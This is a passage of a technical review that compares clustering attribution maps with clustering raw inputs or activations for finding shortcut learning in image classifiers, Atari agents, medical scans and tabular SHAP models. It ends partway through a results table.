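SpRAy made its one real discovery in the class "aeroplane". Here the photographs did form some clusters, with aircraft flying in front of a clear blue sky in one group and the others mostly standing on runways or in front of airport buildings. The neural network's maps had large gaps between several of their smallest eigenvalues. They also included a small cluster from photographs with blue sky, but the relevance in these maps lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

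The edges came from the preprocessing. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. They then cropped the result to its central 227 × 227 pixels. For a landscape photograph of an aircraft in the air, this adds smooth blue bands above and below. Someone with only the image clusters would have seen that many of the aeroplane photographs show blue sky, and might have guessed that the network used it, but would have found no sign of the padding. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that a manual inspection of maps from all 20 classes had also missed the fault.

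To test the explanation, they made the images square in five other ways and recorded how the "aeroplane" score changed. They mirrored the picture into the empty area, cropped the photograph so it needed no padding, or filled the empty area with sky blue, a random uniform colour or random noise.

For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average score. Random noise lowered it most, and removed the relevance at the borders while leaving the centre of the maps almost unchanged. A random uniform colour lowered the score less than noise did. Sky blue lowered it least, and slightly raised it in two individual examples. These results are consistent with the network treating a smooth, preferably blue border as evidence for an aeroplane.

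The test also worked on photographs without aeroplanes. Mirroring, cropping and noise reduced their "aeroplane" scores, but padding with a suitable uniform colour raised them. Uniform padding had a stronger effect on the roughly 3,800 landscape photographs, which are padded above and below, than on the roughly 900 portrait ones, which are padded at the sides. This matches the maps, where the top and bottom borders had the most relevance. The researchers suggest this is because a camera pointed at the sky leaves out objects on the ground, so the top and bottom of such pictures tend to be empty.

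Cropping also enlarges the aircraft and can cut parts of it off, so comparing noise with uniform colours better isolates the border's effect. The problem is also modest, since most of the network's positive relevance for aeroplanes lay on the aircraft, and the border was a consistent but secondary source of evidence.

The published averages cover either all aeroplane photographs or all the others. They establish that the network uses the border, but they do not compare the photographs in the small cluster with the rest. If the cluster collects the images for which the border matters most, noise should lower their scores more than those of other aeroplane photographs. This would have been easy to check, since the cluster labels were already available.

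### A shortcut that nearly every example shares

Boats had the second-clearest group structure among the Fisher vector maps, after horses, with a main group and one or two weakly connected smaller ones. The relevance lay on the water, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against the label because they hid the water behind them. The Fisher vector classifier predicted "aeroplane" for a photograph of a shipwreck on land, with strong evidence against "boat", while the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for a boat in the neural network. The photographs themselves grouped by general visual similarity, apart from one outlying sunset, and the network's maps followed the varied shapes of hulls and sails.

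Clustering finds differences between examples, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that applies to every example. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in almost all the boat photographs. If water had dominated all the maps equally, they would have formed one group with no eigengap, much like the maps of a model with no shortcut.

The Fisher vector classifier's aeroplanes were a similar case. The classifier relied on featureless background in the upper half of the picture, especially the upper left. The researchers saw this when they looked closely at the t-SNE plot of the attribution maps, but it was much less apparent in the eigenvalues. So a missing eigengap is not evidence that a model is sound. One remedy is to average the maps over the whole class. For boats, relevance in the average map was concentrated at the bottom of the picture, which reveals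 the reliance on water without any clustering.

### Phases of play in two Atari games

The Atari experiments applied the same procedure to time series. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded about 95 seconds of play by a trained network in each of two games, Breakout (931 time points) and Video Pinball (941 time points). At each time point they saved the game frame and an attribution map for the chosen move.

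In both games, the frames had a series of eigenvalues close to zero, so they split into many small groups, mostly short stretches of time. The attribution maps formed fewer, larger groups. For Breakout, the maps had two eigenvalues close to zero, followed by two large gaps. For Video Pinball, they had three eigenvalues very close to zero, followed by a smaller but still distinct gap.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The largest group of maps covered the early part of the game, up to about time point 300, when most of the wall was intact. A smaller, disconnected group came from the end, after about time point 850. By then the network had opened a tunnel at the side of the wall and sent the ball through it, so the ball bounced around above the bricks and scored quickly.

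In Video Pinball, the network had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table, without using the flippers. Up to about time point 225, it moved the ball towards a pipe at the top right, where four passes earn an extra ball. This phase took up about 30% of the recording and formed one cluster of maps. The network then moved the ball to the top left and passed it repeatedly through another pipe for about half of the recording. This single strategy formed two clusters, one for a high ball and one for a low ball, because the relevance fell in different places, as it had with the portrait and landscape tags.

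The neighbour graph may explain the difference between frames and maps. If the rule used for the photographs applied here too, each frame had links to only about seven others. Each frame is usually most similar to those just before and after it, so the graph mostly links frames within short stretches of play. Bricks that have disappeared also stay gone, which keeps early and late frames apart. An attribution map gives little relevance to parts of the screen that do not matter for the current move, so two moments far apart in the game can have similar maps if the network is doing the same thing in both.

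The game results are suggestive, but they establish less than the results from photographs. Maps change gradually during play, so clusters would probably match periods of play to some extent even without distinct strategies. The researchers had already identified the phases by watching the games, analysed one recording per game, and did not alter the screen to test the clusters. Each map also explains whichever move the network preferred at that moment, which raises the same problem as explaining each image for its own predicted class. The possible moves usually had similar predicted rewards, but their maps may still have differed.

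### How fair was the comparison?

Both image classifiers are now old designs, and downsampling put the photographs at a disadvantage in the comparison with relevance maps. Shrinking a photograph 480 pixels wide to 20 columns leaves one value for every 24 pixels of width, and small lettering largely disappears at that resolution. Relevance maps lose less because the method sums relevance within each cell, so a tag with high relevance still produces a cell with a high total. Clustering the photographs may therefore have failed to reveal the tag partly because the preprocessing had nearly erased it. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results with 50 × 50 grids, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. Even at full resolution, a few hundred pixels of lettering would contribute little to the distance between two photographs compared with grass, sky and horses.

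The comparison between the two models has a similar weakness because the researchers used different LRP rules for them. The rule for the Fisher vector classifier spreads relevance evenly over each image patch, which makes its maps much coarser. Coarse maps overlap more easily, so they may form tidier clusters for that reason alone. This doesn't affect the finding about the tag, since removing the tag changed the output of only one of the models, but it may complicate the finding about the hurdles.

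The number of clusters also depended on how someone read the eigenvalues, and other researchers have struggled with this step. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on five image datasets with known spurious features. They used attributions from hidden layers, and the choice of layer strongly affected the results. Clustering algorithms such as k-means almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. They did this in ViRelAy, a program that displays images, attribution maps and clusters together (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*).

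Even then, SpRAy was reliable only on simple artificial images in which the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. When the feature was a person's gender, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable groups. They also added a watermark to portraits, making it usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. Among 500 portraits without a smile, 10 had the bold watermark. SpRAy picked out 30 portraits, and only 6 of those had the bold watermark.

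That is a poor result for the kind of feature that made SpRAy known, but the task was harder than finding the copyright tag in the horse photographs. The horse class was close to a best case because the tag was either present or absent and appeared on about a fifth of the images. The watermark was on every portrait, varied continuously in strength, and was bold on only 2% of the unsmiling faces. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could have reproduced even their successful groupings. Some of their clusters also followed features they had not planned for, such as a black bar across a few microscope images or the background colour of portraits. These may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels to check.

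Later versions of SpRAy changed how users look for clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) draws its t-SNE and UMAP plots from the coordinates that spectral clustering computes, which the original method did not use for plotting. Anders and colleagues also describe a way to rank classes by how easily a linear boundary can separate their clusters, so that users know where to look first.

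The 2019 study also gives no measure of agreement between the image clusters and the map clusters. Such a measure would have helped little for the horses. If the photographs form a single cluster, as their eigenvalues suggest, their adjusted Rand index with any division of the maps is 0, because A equals M and T equals B in the notation used earlier, which makes the numerator 0. The boats, aeroplanes and game frames had more structure, and for them a cross-table of the two sets of clusters would have shown which examples were grouped differently.

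The comparison leaves out activations, although other researchers had already examined them in Atari players. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states, plotted them with t-SNE and interpreted the resulting groups by hand. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) divides Breakout states into 20 clusters, one of which matches the digging of the left tunnel, but it clusters the two t-SNE coordinates and the network's estimate of future reward rather than the activations themselves. Its 20 clusters don't contradict the two or three groups of maps in the 2019 study, because it fixed the number of clusters in advance and used a different recording. Finding out whether activations would have grouped the game more like the frames or more like the maps would require clustering all three from the same recording.

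## Do later comparisons on other kinds of data agree?

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) found that clustering photographs and game frames grouped them by overall appearance, while clustering attribution maps came closer to grouping by what the model used. Other researchers have since repeated at least part of this comparison on engine noise, brain scans and skin photographs. They also got different groups depending on which type of data they clustered, but most judged the differences by eye, and few checked whether the model's output depended on the feature a cluster seemed to show.

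### Engine noise

Only one of these studies clustered inputs, activations and attributions for the same model. *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2024) presents DAVOTS, a program that draws each example as a row of coloured pixels showing the raw time series, then the activations of one layer, then the attributions. The user picks one of the three, and the program clusters it hierarchically and sorts the rows so that similar examples are close together. If bands of similar colour also appear in the other two columns, those data types group the examples in much the same way.

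Schlegel and Keim tried this on a convolutional network trained on the public benchmark FordA to label engine-noise recordings as normal or abnormal. For each ordering, they used Ward's method with a distance that rescales every series by its maximum.

Sorting by attributions produced bands in the attributions and, in several places, matching bands in the raw series. Sorting by the raw series made its bands clearer, but the attribution bands mostly disappeared. Sorting by activations produced patterns in all three columns in some stretches, but in others the raw series looked like noise.

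This asymmetry is plausible, because the distance between two raw series weights every time point equally, including those the network ignores. But part of the match between attributions and raw series may come from how attributions are computed. Many attribution methods multiply the input by a slope, so the raw series is a factor in its own attribution map. Two recordings with similar maps will then tend to have similar values wherever the attributions are large, even if the network has learned little. Repeating the comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the match comes from this multiplication.

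Schlegel and Keim call their findings preliminary. They examined one network and compared the columns by eye. They computed only one score, which measures how similar neighbouring rows are after sorting, and used it to choose between clustering methods, not to compare data types.

*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023), a related study of the same recordings, does include a score for each data type. It projected the data onto two dimensions with eight methods, including t-SNE and UMAP, rather than clustering it, and scored how well each projection separated the classes. The raw series scored low, their Fourier transforms (which describe a recording by its frequencies) somewhat better, and the last layer's activations better again. The attributions separated the predicted classes even more, although this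 depended on the attribution and projection methods.

The score favoured activations and attributions because it gave more weight to separation by predicted class than by true class. A network's last layer is trained to separate the classes it predicts, so misclassified recordings lay among those of the class the network had predicted. The projections therefore mostly show the network's output. They don't show whether it classifies recordings as abnormal for several different reasons.

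Schlegel and colleagues also altered two recordings until the network changed its prediction. The altered recordings hardly moved in the projection of the raw series, but they crossed to the other cluster in the projection of the activations and moved even further in the projection of the attributions. However, if the attributions were computed for the predicted class, part of the movement in their projection comes from explaining a different output.

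### Brain scans

In the 2025 study *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer and colleagues trained the same small network on eight versions of a dataset with 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy controls. Four versions showed the whole head, and the other four were skull-stripped, meaning that software had removed everything except the brain. In each set of four, one version kept the original grey values and three were binarised at increasing brightness thresholds. Binarising makes every point either black or white, which removes the texture of the tissue but keeps its shape.

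The researchers applied the SpRAy procedure to both the scans and the LRP maps of all eight models. Their main figure compares three of the models. The table gives each model's average accuracy on held-out scans from ADNI, the public collection used for training, and on 759 scans from two Austrian cohorts.

| Training scans | Accuracy on ADNI | Accuracy on Austrian scans | Do map clusters match diagnosis? |
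|---|---|---|---|
| Skull-stripped, original grey values (reference model) | 81.6% | 72.9% | No |
| Skull-stripped, binarised at 27.5% | 79.6% | 52.2% | No |
| Whole head, binarised at 41.25% | 78.0% | 69.5% | Yes |

The scans did not cluster by diagnosis in any of the three sets, and the attribution maps did so only for the whole-head model. That model and the reference model had similar accuracy on ADNI, so similar accuracy does not imply similar map clusters. This agrees with the result on the horse photographs, where two equally accurate classifiers had differently structured maps.

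The match with diagnosis does not show that the whole-head model reasons better. Its maps formed three groups, one of which had relevance on the skull. The researchers describe this as an unexpected strategy for recognising Alzheimer's disease. The model also lost 8.5 percentage points on the Austrian scans, almost as much as the 8.7 points the reference model lost.

The procedure may also have partly produced the match, because the researchers clustered patients and controls together, and each map may have explained its own predicted class. But that can't be the whole explanation, since the same procedure produced no such split for the other two models.

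The reference model's errors are more informative. The maps of healthy people it had labelled as patients formed two groups, one with relevance in the temporal lobe and one with more relevance around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. These scans all had the same true and predicted labels, so the labels cannot explain the split. The maps of patients it had labelled as healthy formed a single group.

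Tinauer and colleagues judge the match from t-SNE plots and give no agreement score. As with the horse photographs, the plots started from the same graph as the clustering. The 990 patient scans also came from only 159 people, about six each, so a nearest-neighbour graph may mostly link scans of the same person, which would hide any weaker grouping by disease.

The study's main conclusion, that skull-stripping gives the network a shortcut, rests largely on other evidence. A model trained on skull-stripped scans binarised at the highest threshold was as accurate as the reference model (81.6%), although its scans contained no grey values. In the average maps, most of the relevance lay along the edge of the brain, which skull-stripping turns into a sharp contour. The model trained on ordinary whole-head scans was less accurate on ADNI (71.1%), but its accuracy did not drop on the Austrian scans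 (72.3%). The researchers found that skull-stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes between the two sources, which may explain why the other models were less accurate on the Austrian scans.

### Clustering images and maps together

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, object to SpRAy because an attribution map shows where the relevance lies but not what is there. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, an unusual structure at the lower edge of the lesion and a ruler at the bottom of the picture can produce similar maps. Clustering the photographs alone, however, reveals nothing about the model.

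Their method, GEBI (Global Explanations for Bias Identification), clusters both together. It first shortens each photograph to 10 numbers and each map to 20 with Isomap, a technique that tries to preserve distances measured along chains of near neighbours. It then joins the two lists and clusters the result. The squared distance between two examples becomes the sum of two parts:

d² = d²(photographs) + d²(maps)

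The researcher chooses the balance between the parts. Mikołajczyk and colleagues report that representing the photographs with about half as many numbers as the maps worked best for them, and they recommend deciding again how many to use for each when the problem changes.

The paper tests GEBI on a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant, using photographs from the public ISIC archive. An appendix compares GEBI with clustering either data type alone, with four clusters in every case.

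| What was clustered | How it was shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | Resizing | Two large clusters, one of 14 images and one of 4 |
| Photographs | Resizing | One large cluster, one of 10 images, one of 1 and one empty |
| Maps | Isomap | Four clusters of similar size, with black frames in all of them |
| Photographs | Isomap | Four clusters, mostly by colour |
| Both | Isomap | Four clusters, including one with black frames and one with most of the ruler marks |

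The first two rows resemble the horse result, since the photographs formed one main group and the maps formed more than one. But replacing resizing with Isomap changed the clusters about as much as switching from photographs to maps did. A comparison of data types is therefore hard to interpret unless it also varies the preprocessing.

The black frames, which some skin cameras leave around the picture, and the rulers both looked like possible spurious features. To test whether the network used them, Mikołajczyk and colleagues added each one to 884 photographs and measured the change in malignancy score. For comparison, they also added a red circle, which does not occur naturally in the data. Frames changed the scores of benign lesions by 32 percentage points on average, and the number the network called malignant rose from 31 to 228. Rulers changed the scores by only 1.2 points, slightly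 less than the red circle's 1.5.

So the combined clustering found one feature that strongly affected the network and one that hardly did. It can find the second kind because two photographs with rulers are close in the first part of the distance formula's sum when they look alike, whether or not the network uses the rulers. A combined cluster is therefore weaker evidence about the model than a cluster of maps, and it is more important to test it with an intervention.

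Clustering the maps alone had the opposite problem. It scattered the framed photographs over all four clusters, even though the network reacted strongly to black frames. This may be because the frames received little or no credit in the maps, as happens with black lettering measured against a black baseline.

The frame test has its own weakness, because a frame covers much more of the picture than a thin circle. Adding a frame of the same size in another colour would show whether black frames in particular matter.

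### Datasets with known spurious features

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets in which the spurious feature was labelled, so they could count how many examples landed in the right cluster, which none of the studies discussed so far could do. SpRAy was reliable for only one of the five features, the background brightness of artificial images of squares.

Delzer and Bender introduce the method with a simpler case, coloured handwritten digits. Half of the zeros were red, and all other digits were white. The attributions for the zeros formed two clear clusters, which they interpret as two strategies, with the network recognising one group by its colour and the other by its shape.

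The example shows that SpRAy can work, but not that attributions were necessary. A red zero and a white zero differ in many pixel values, so clustering the images would probably have produced the same two groups. The same applies to the squares, where the background fills most of the picture. Delzer and Bender did not cluster the raw images for comparison.

The results on tissue samples are more revealing. The task was to recognise cancer, and the spurious feature was a difference in colour between images from two hospitals. In one version of the dataset, half of the healthy samples came from each hospital. SpRAy divided these into two groups, with 71% of one group coming from one hospital and 65% of the other group coming from the other hospital. Guessing would have achieved about 50%. Of the 500 cancerous samples, only 10 came from the rarer hospital. SpRAy picked out 11 samples, and 9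 of them were from that hospital.

Rare groups are therefore not always harder to find than common ones. Delzer and Bender suspect that large differences in group size contributed to SpRAy's failures. This may be true of the portraits with watermarks, but it can't be the reason for the poor result on healthy tissue, where the groups were the same size.

They also found that readable attribution maps did not always produce useful clusters. Some maps of portraits were easy to interpret but clustered badly, while maps of the squares looked poor but clustered well. They suggest that, to cluster well, maps need to be consistent within a group and distinct between groups, which a person cannot judge from a few good examples.

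Using faulty clusters to correct a model can make it less accurate. Another of the datasets contained images of ovarian follicles, which the network had to sort by maturity but tended to sort by size. Without correction, its accuracy averaged 72.5% over the four combinations of maturity and size. One correction method, which trains the network to be less sensitive to size, raised the average to 79.8% with the true size labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy's clusters. The results are noisy, however, as a different method did slightly better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones (78.3% against 76.6%).

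### Grouping by content, then comparing attributions

Another approach forms groups from one type of data and uses attributions to interpret them. Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022) developed it in *IMACS* to compare two image classifiers. They cluster pieces of images, rather than whole images, by their activations in a third network trained on ImageNet. Activations from either classifier would not work because each network arranges its activations differently. The third network groups similar-looking pieces together for both classifiers.

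For each classifier, the method samples 100 images, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. It cuts every image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a quick attribution method picks the five most influential pieces per image. The method then computes Shapley values for these pieces, blurring a piece to represent its absence. K-means clusters all 1,000 pieces by the third network's activations. The user then compares the two classifiers' attributions within each cluster.

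Schoop and colleagues tested this by planting a watermark. They trained two classifiers to recognise five kinds of flower, one of them on data in which half of the sunflower pictures had a watermark at a random position. On a test set with watermarks on half of the pictures of every flower, the classifier trained with watermarks was 79.6% accurate and the ordinary one was 95.1% accurate. One cluster of image pieces consisted almost entirely of watermarks. Attributions for these pieces were near zero in the ordinary classifier, but in the other classifier their average was the highest of any cluster.

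A watermark that appears in different places would be difficult for SpRAy on pixel maps, because the maps depend on position. IMACS avoids this problem by ignoring where a piece came from, but this means it cannot easily detect a fault that depends on position. In the aeroplane photographs, for example, it would probably have put pieces of blue padding in the same cluster as pieces of real sky.

The researchers also compared a trained classifier with an untrained one. The third network still produced clusters of similar-looking pieces, but the untrained classifier's attributions were near zero in every cluster. One therefore can't learn about the classifier from the clusters alone, because they only group image pieces so that their attributions can be compared. The classifiers still have some influence on the clusters, since a piece is included in the analysis only if it was important to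 at least one of them.

The second case had no planted fault. It compared two land-use classifiers, one trained on satellite images of Europe and the other on images of the United States. The European classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on its own test images but only 38.7% on the American images. The clusters suggested a reason for its mistakes about residential areas. It gave high attributions to greenery, and almost all the green pieces in one cluster came from images it had wrongly called residential. The American classifier also responded to angled roofs, small buildings and streets. Schoop and colleagues did not alter the greenery to see whether the predictions changed, so this explanation is less well supported than the one for the watermark.

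More recent work also combines activations with attributions. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) pairs an analysis of latent regimes with attribution for Aurora, a weather model. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) uses k-means to sort the positions in a layer of the image network VGG-16 into eight clusters by their activations. It then measures how much relevance passes jointly through a cluster in an early layer and a cluster in a late one. For photographs of a goldfish and a tench, the most relevant pairs highlighted distinct parts of the picture. As in IMACS, the method forms groups by similarity and then uses relevance to find which ones matter for the prediction.

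## Does clustering the attributions of tabular data find better groups than clustering the features?

Each column in a table of patients, firms or engines has a fixed meaning, so attributions don't depend on position as they do in images. But the columns often have different units, and many may be irrelevant to the question. Supervised clustering, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, addresses both problems by clustering a model's SHAP values. These values share one unit and reflect each feature only to the extent that it changes the prediction.

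Studies that compare the two approaches usually report that clustering the attributions gave better groups. However, they measure "better" in different ways, and some of their measures favour attributions by construction.

The clusters also depend on how someone prepared the table, even though the attributions share units. Suppose a table contains the same feature twice and a linear model divides its weight equally between the copies. Each copy gets half the attribution, so the feature's total contribution to squared distances falls by half (2 × ½² = ½). *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a related problem, in which sorting a feature's values into different buckets can change the feature's rank among the SHAP values.

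### Explaining the model's output

Lundberg and Lee tested the idea on 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study. They used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict a cognitive score from the activity of 200 groups of genes. They then built hierarchical clusterings from the gene data, the SHAP values and the attributions from Saabas's older method for decision trees.

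They compared the clusterings by predicting each cluster's mean for all its members and computing R², the share of variance these predictions explain. R² is 1 when every participant forms a separate cluster and 0 when all participants are in one cluster, so a good clustering keeps R² high as clusters merge. Clusters of the gene data did no better than random ones. Clusters of Saabas attributions did significantly better, and clusters of SHAP values did better still.

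*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) added a test on census data. XGBoost predicted the log-odds that each of 2,000 people earned at least $50,000 a year, and the SHAP values formed visible subgroups of people whose predictions had similar reasons. SHAP values again explained more of the variance in the model's output than Saabas attributions did, but this study did not cluster the raw features.

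*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) compared clustering attributions with clustering the raw features. Basu trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on census data, ran k-means on both, and measured R² for different numbers of clusters. Several kinds of Shapley value reached a high R² with very few clusters. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for similar inputs, needed more clusters, and the raw features needed the most, "as expected". The order was the same when the attributions explained the model's error instead of its output.

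Clustering SHAP values should give a high R², which measures how similar the predictions are within clusters, because SHAP values add up to the prediction minus a baseline. If two rows of M attributions are a distance d apart, their predictions differ by at most √M × d. With four features and a distance of 0.1, for example, the predictions differ by at most 0.2. Rows in a tight cluster of SHAP values must therefore have similar predictions, while similar raw features don't guarantee this.

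Clustering the predictions alone could give an even higher R². If the predictions are spread evenly over a range, cutting the range into ten equal slices gives an R² of 0.99. But each slice would mix people who have the same prediction for different reasons, and supervised clustering is meant to separate them. A fair test would need to include clusters of the predictions alone as a baseline.

Lundberg and Lee describe their R² as the share of variance in the cognitive scores themselves, which sounds like a harder test, but they mention no held-out participants. If they trained the model on the same 518 people, its attributions contained information about those people's scores.

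Additivity can't explain everything, though. Saabas attributions also add up to the prediction, and they did worse than SHAP values. Stronger evidence comes from one of Basu's variants, which divides the variance of the model's output, rather than the prediction, among the features. Knowing all the features removes all the variance, so these attributions have the same total for every row, and the total carries no information about the prediction. They still needed very few clusters, probably because they, too, are small for features the model hardly uses.

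### Tighter groups

Other studies judge clusters by how compact and well separated they are. Gramegna and Giudici (2021), in *SHAP and LIME*, compared the two attribution methods on credit risk. They started with more than two million records of small and medium-sized Italian firms and removed most of those for firms that had not defaulted, which left about 139,000 records, including 27,200 defaults. They trained XGBoost on 70% of these to predict default, then clustered the attributions of the remaining 30% over 46 features.

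They used two indices. The silhouette compares each example's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and higher is better. The Davies–Bouldin index measures how much each cluster overlaps with the one most similar to it, and lower is better. They also trained random forests, another method that combines decision trees, to predict default from the attributions. They scored the forests by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random firm that defaulted as riskier than a random one that did not.

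| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, k-means | 0.143 | 0.370 |
| Silhouette, spectral clustering | 0.141 | 0.370 |
| Davies–Bouldin, k-means | 2.325 | 1.126 |
| Davies–Bouldin, spectral clustering | 2.329 | 1.106 |
| Mean AUC over 50 runs | 0.839 | 0.864 |

SHAP values scored best on every measure, but the study has no raw-feature baseline, so it cannot show that attributions beat features. The silhouette score was highest with two clusters for both methods, which Gramegna and Giudici consider consistent with the task of predicting default. The clusters may therefore do little more than separate firms likely to default from those unlikely to, which the model's output already does. The AUC result also follows partly from how SHAP works, because adding up a firm's SHAP values recovers XGBoost's own prediction.

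Their distance measure rescaled each column by its spread, which may have removed some of the benefit of using attributions. Rescaling increases the influence of features that the model uses only slightly. In a linear model, dividing every column of SHAP values by its standard deviation gives back the standardised inputs, apart from their signs.

Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) compared attributions with features in *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis*. They had 59,077 images of measurements from semiconductor manufacturing, and experts had labelled about 1,000 of these as one of two kinds of fault. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input, reduced each image to 20 features. The researchers reduced these further with UMAP and clustered the result with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves the examples between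 them unclustered.

Clustering the features with HDBSCAN left 2% to 7% of the images unclustered, depending on the run, and did not separate either kind of fault. Clustering SHAP values from a neural network trained on the labels left about 0.1% unclustered. One cluster contained most of the faults of one kind, and two others contained most of the other kind. These clusters are useful for finding similar faults, but the clustering did not discover the categories, because the network had already learned them from the experts' labels.

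A less accurate model can still produce neat clusters. A second network, trained on the same images with a different normalisation, detected 73% of the known faults of one kind, compared with 93% for the first. Its SHAP values clustered almost as neatly, with 0.5% of images not assigned to a cluster. The two clusterings had a normalised mutual information of 0.86, where 1 means identical.

Cohen and colleagues also studied simulated aircraft engines, using a model whose predictions included each engine's remaining life. The SHAP values for that prediction formed two clusters, which a simple rule about altitude could separate almost perfectly. The clusters therefore probably reflected how the model handled flight conditions rather than two ways for an engine to wear out. The researchers suggest that a model adjusted for operating conditions might show the engines' deterioration more clearly.

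A silhouette or a count of leftover examples depends on the distances in the clustered table. A better score for SHAP values shows that the explanations form tighter groups, but the patients or engines themselves may still vary smoothly. Researchers can also choose a clustering because its groups are well separated, which makes the separation weak evidence that the subgroups are real. *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* tried three clustering algorithms on SHAP values and chose the combination of algorithm and cluster number that gave clearly separated, interpretable subgroups. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, which clusters repeated fits of a model by their attributions, concludes that finding more than one cluster is not by itself evidence of anything.

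### Two routes to the same diagnosis

The case for supervised clustering is clearest when people with the same prediction have different attributions. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, began by simulating this. They drew 1,500 examples with ten features, spread evenly so that the features had no clusters. An example usually belonged to class 1 if its first two features were both positive, to class 2 if both were negative, and to class 3 if their signs differed, which could happen in two ways.

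XGBoost classified 90% of the held-out examples correctly. A UMAP plot of the features showed no groups, but the SHAP values formed four, one for each of the first two classes and one for each of the two ways of being labelled as the third. The examples had no gaps between them, so the gaps between the SHAP groups came from the labelling rule, which changes abruptly where a feature changes sign.

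The real data came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which also supplied the training scans in the skull-stripping study. The table covered 2,422 people and 39 features, including cognitive tests, brain measurements and genetic data. Each person was cognitively normal, mildly impaired or diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or dementia. Lin and Fukuyama rescaled every feature from 0 to 1 and trained XGBoost to predict the diagnosis. It was correct for 93% of 727 held-out people.

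They computed each person's SHAP values with models trained on other people and averaged the results over several repeats. They explained the scores for all three diagnoses, which avoids the problem of explaining each example only for its own class and gave each row 3 × 39 = 117 numbers. HDBSCAN then found seven clusters, two corresponding to normal people, two to mildly impaired people and three to people with Alzheimer's.

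Two of the Alzheimer's clusters had almost identical average predictions, but for different reasons. The main differences were in the Clinical Dementia Rating, which is based on interviews with the patient and a care partner, and the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of abilities such as memory and language.

| Average SHAP value towards Alzheimer's | Cluster 2 | Cluster 5 |
|---|---|---|
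| Clinical Dementia Rating | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Mini-Mental State Examination | 0.22 | 1.21 |

Clustering the predictions alone would have merged these two groups. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the best treatment may differ between them, but they have no treatment data. Clinicians use both tests to assess dementia, so the split may reflect differences in how the tests measure the disease rather than two forms of it.

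The evidence that the features did not show these groups is a UMAP plot of the features, in which the three diagnoses occupied different areas without clear boundaries. The only distinct subgroups were two groups of normal people with different numbers of copies of APOE e4, a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's. Lin and Fukuyama did not cluster the features or calculate how well such clusters would agree with those of the SHAP values. The plots of the features and the SHAP values may also show different people, because UMAP cannot handle missing values and only 737 people had complete records, whereas XGBoost can produce predictions and SHAP values for everyone.

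### Do the subgroups belong to the patients or the model?

A follow-up suggests that the number of subgroups depends heavily on the model. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network on the ADNI data. Their accuracies were similar, at 92%, 93% and 91%, but their SHAP values formed very different patterns:

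| Model | Pattern of SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Many small clusters, matching the tree's final branches |
| XGBoost | Several subgroups within each diagnosis |
| Neural network | A separate cluster of normal people, and a continuous band from mild impairment to Alzheimer's |

This fits how the models work. A decision tree splits people by whether their features lie above or below certain thresholds, and its SHAP values jump at those thresholds even if the people on either side are almost alike. XGBoost adds up many trees, which makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them. A neural network's output can change gradually. When Lin and Fukuyama coloured the network's SHAP values by the XGBoost clusters, members of each cluster still lay near one another, but there were no longer gaps between the clusters. Part of the difference may come from the data, because the network could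 use only the 737 complete records.

The number of XGBoost clusters rose from seven in the 2025 study to eight in the 2026 study, while the number of Alzheimer's clusters fell from three to two. The contrast between the two cognitive tests appeared in both studies, so it seems more reliable than the exact number of clusters. In the simulation, all three models showed the two real routes to class 3, so a subgroup that appears with only one kind of model deserves more suspicion.

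Lin and Fukuyama recommend XGBoost for finding subgroups because its SHAP values cluster well, but they warn that UMAP tends to split data into too many clusters. Using the two together could make a population that varies smoothly appear to have distinct subgroups.

### Recovering known subtypes

A stronger test is whether clustering recovers known groups that researchers hid from the model. In *Clusters in Explanation Space*, Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019) merged the known classes in each of four datasets into two. They trained a random forest to distinguish only the merged classes, then clustered both the features and the SHAP values. They measured how well each clustering matched the original classes using adjusted mutual information, which, like the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance.

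| Dataset | Original classes | Match from features | Match from SHAP values |
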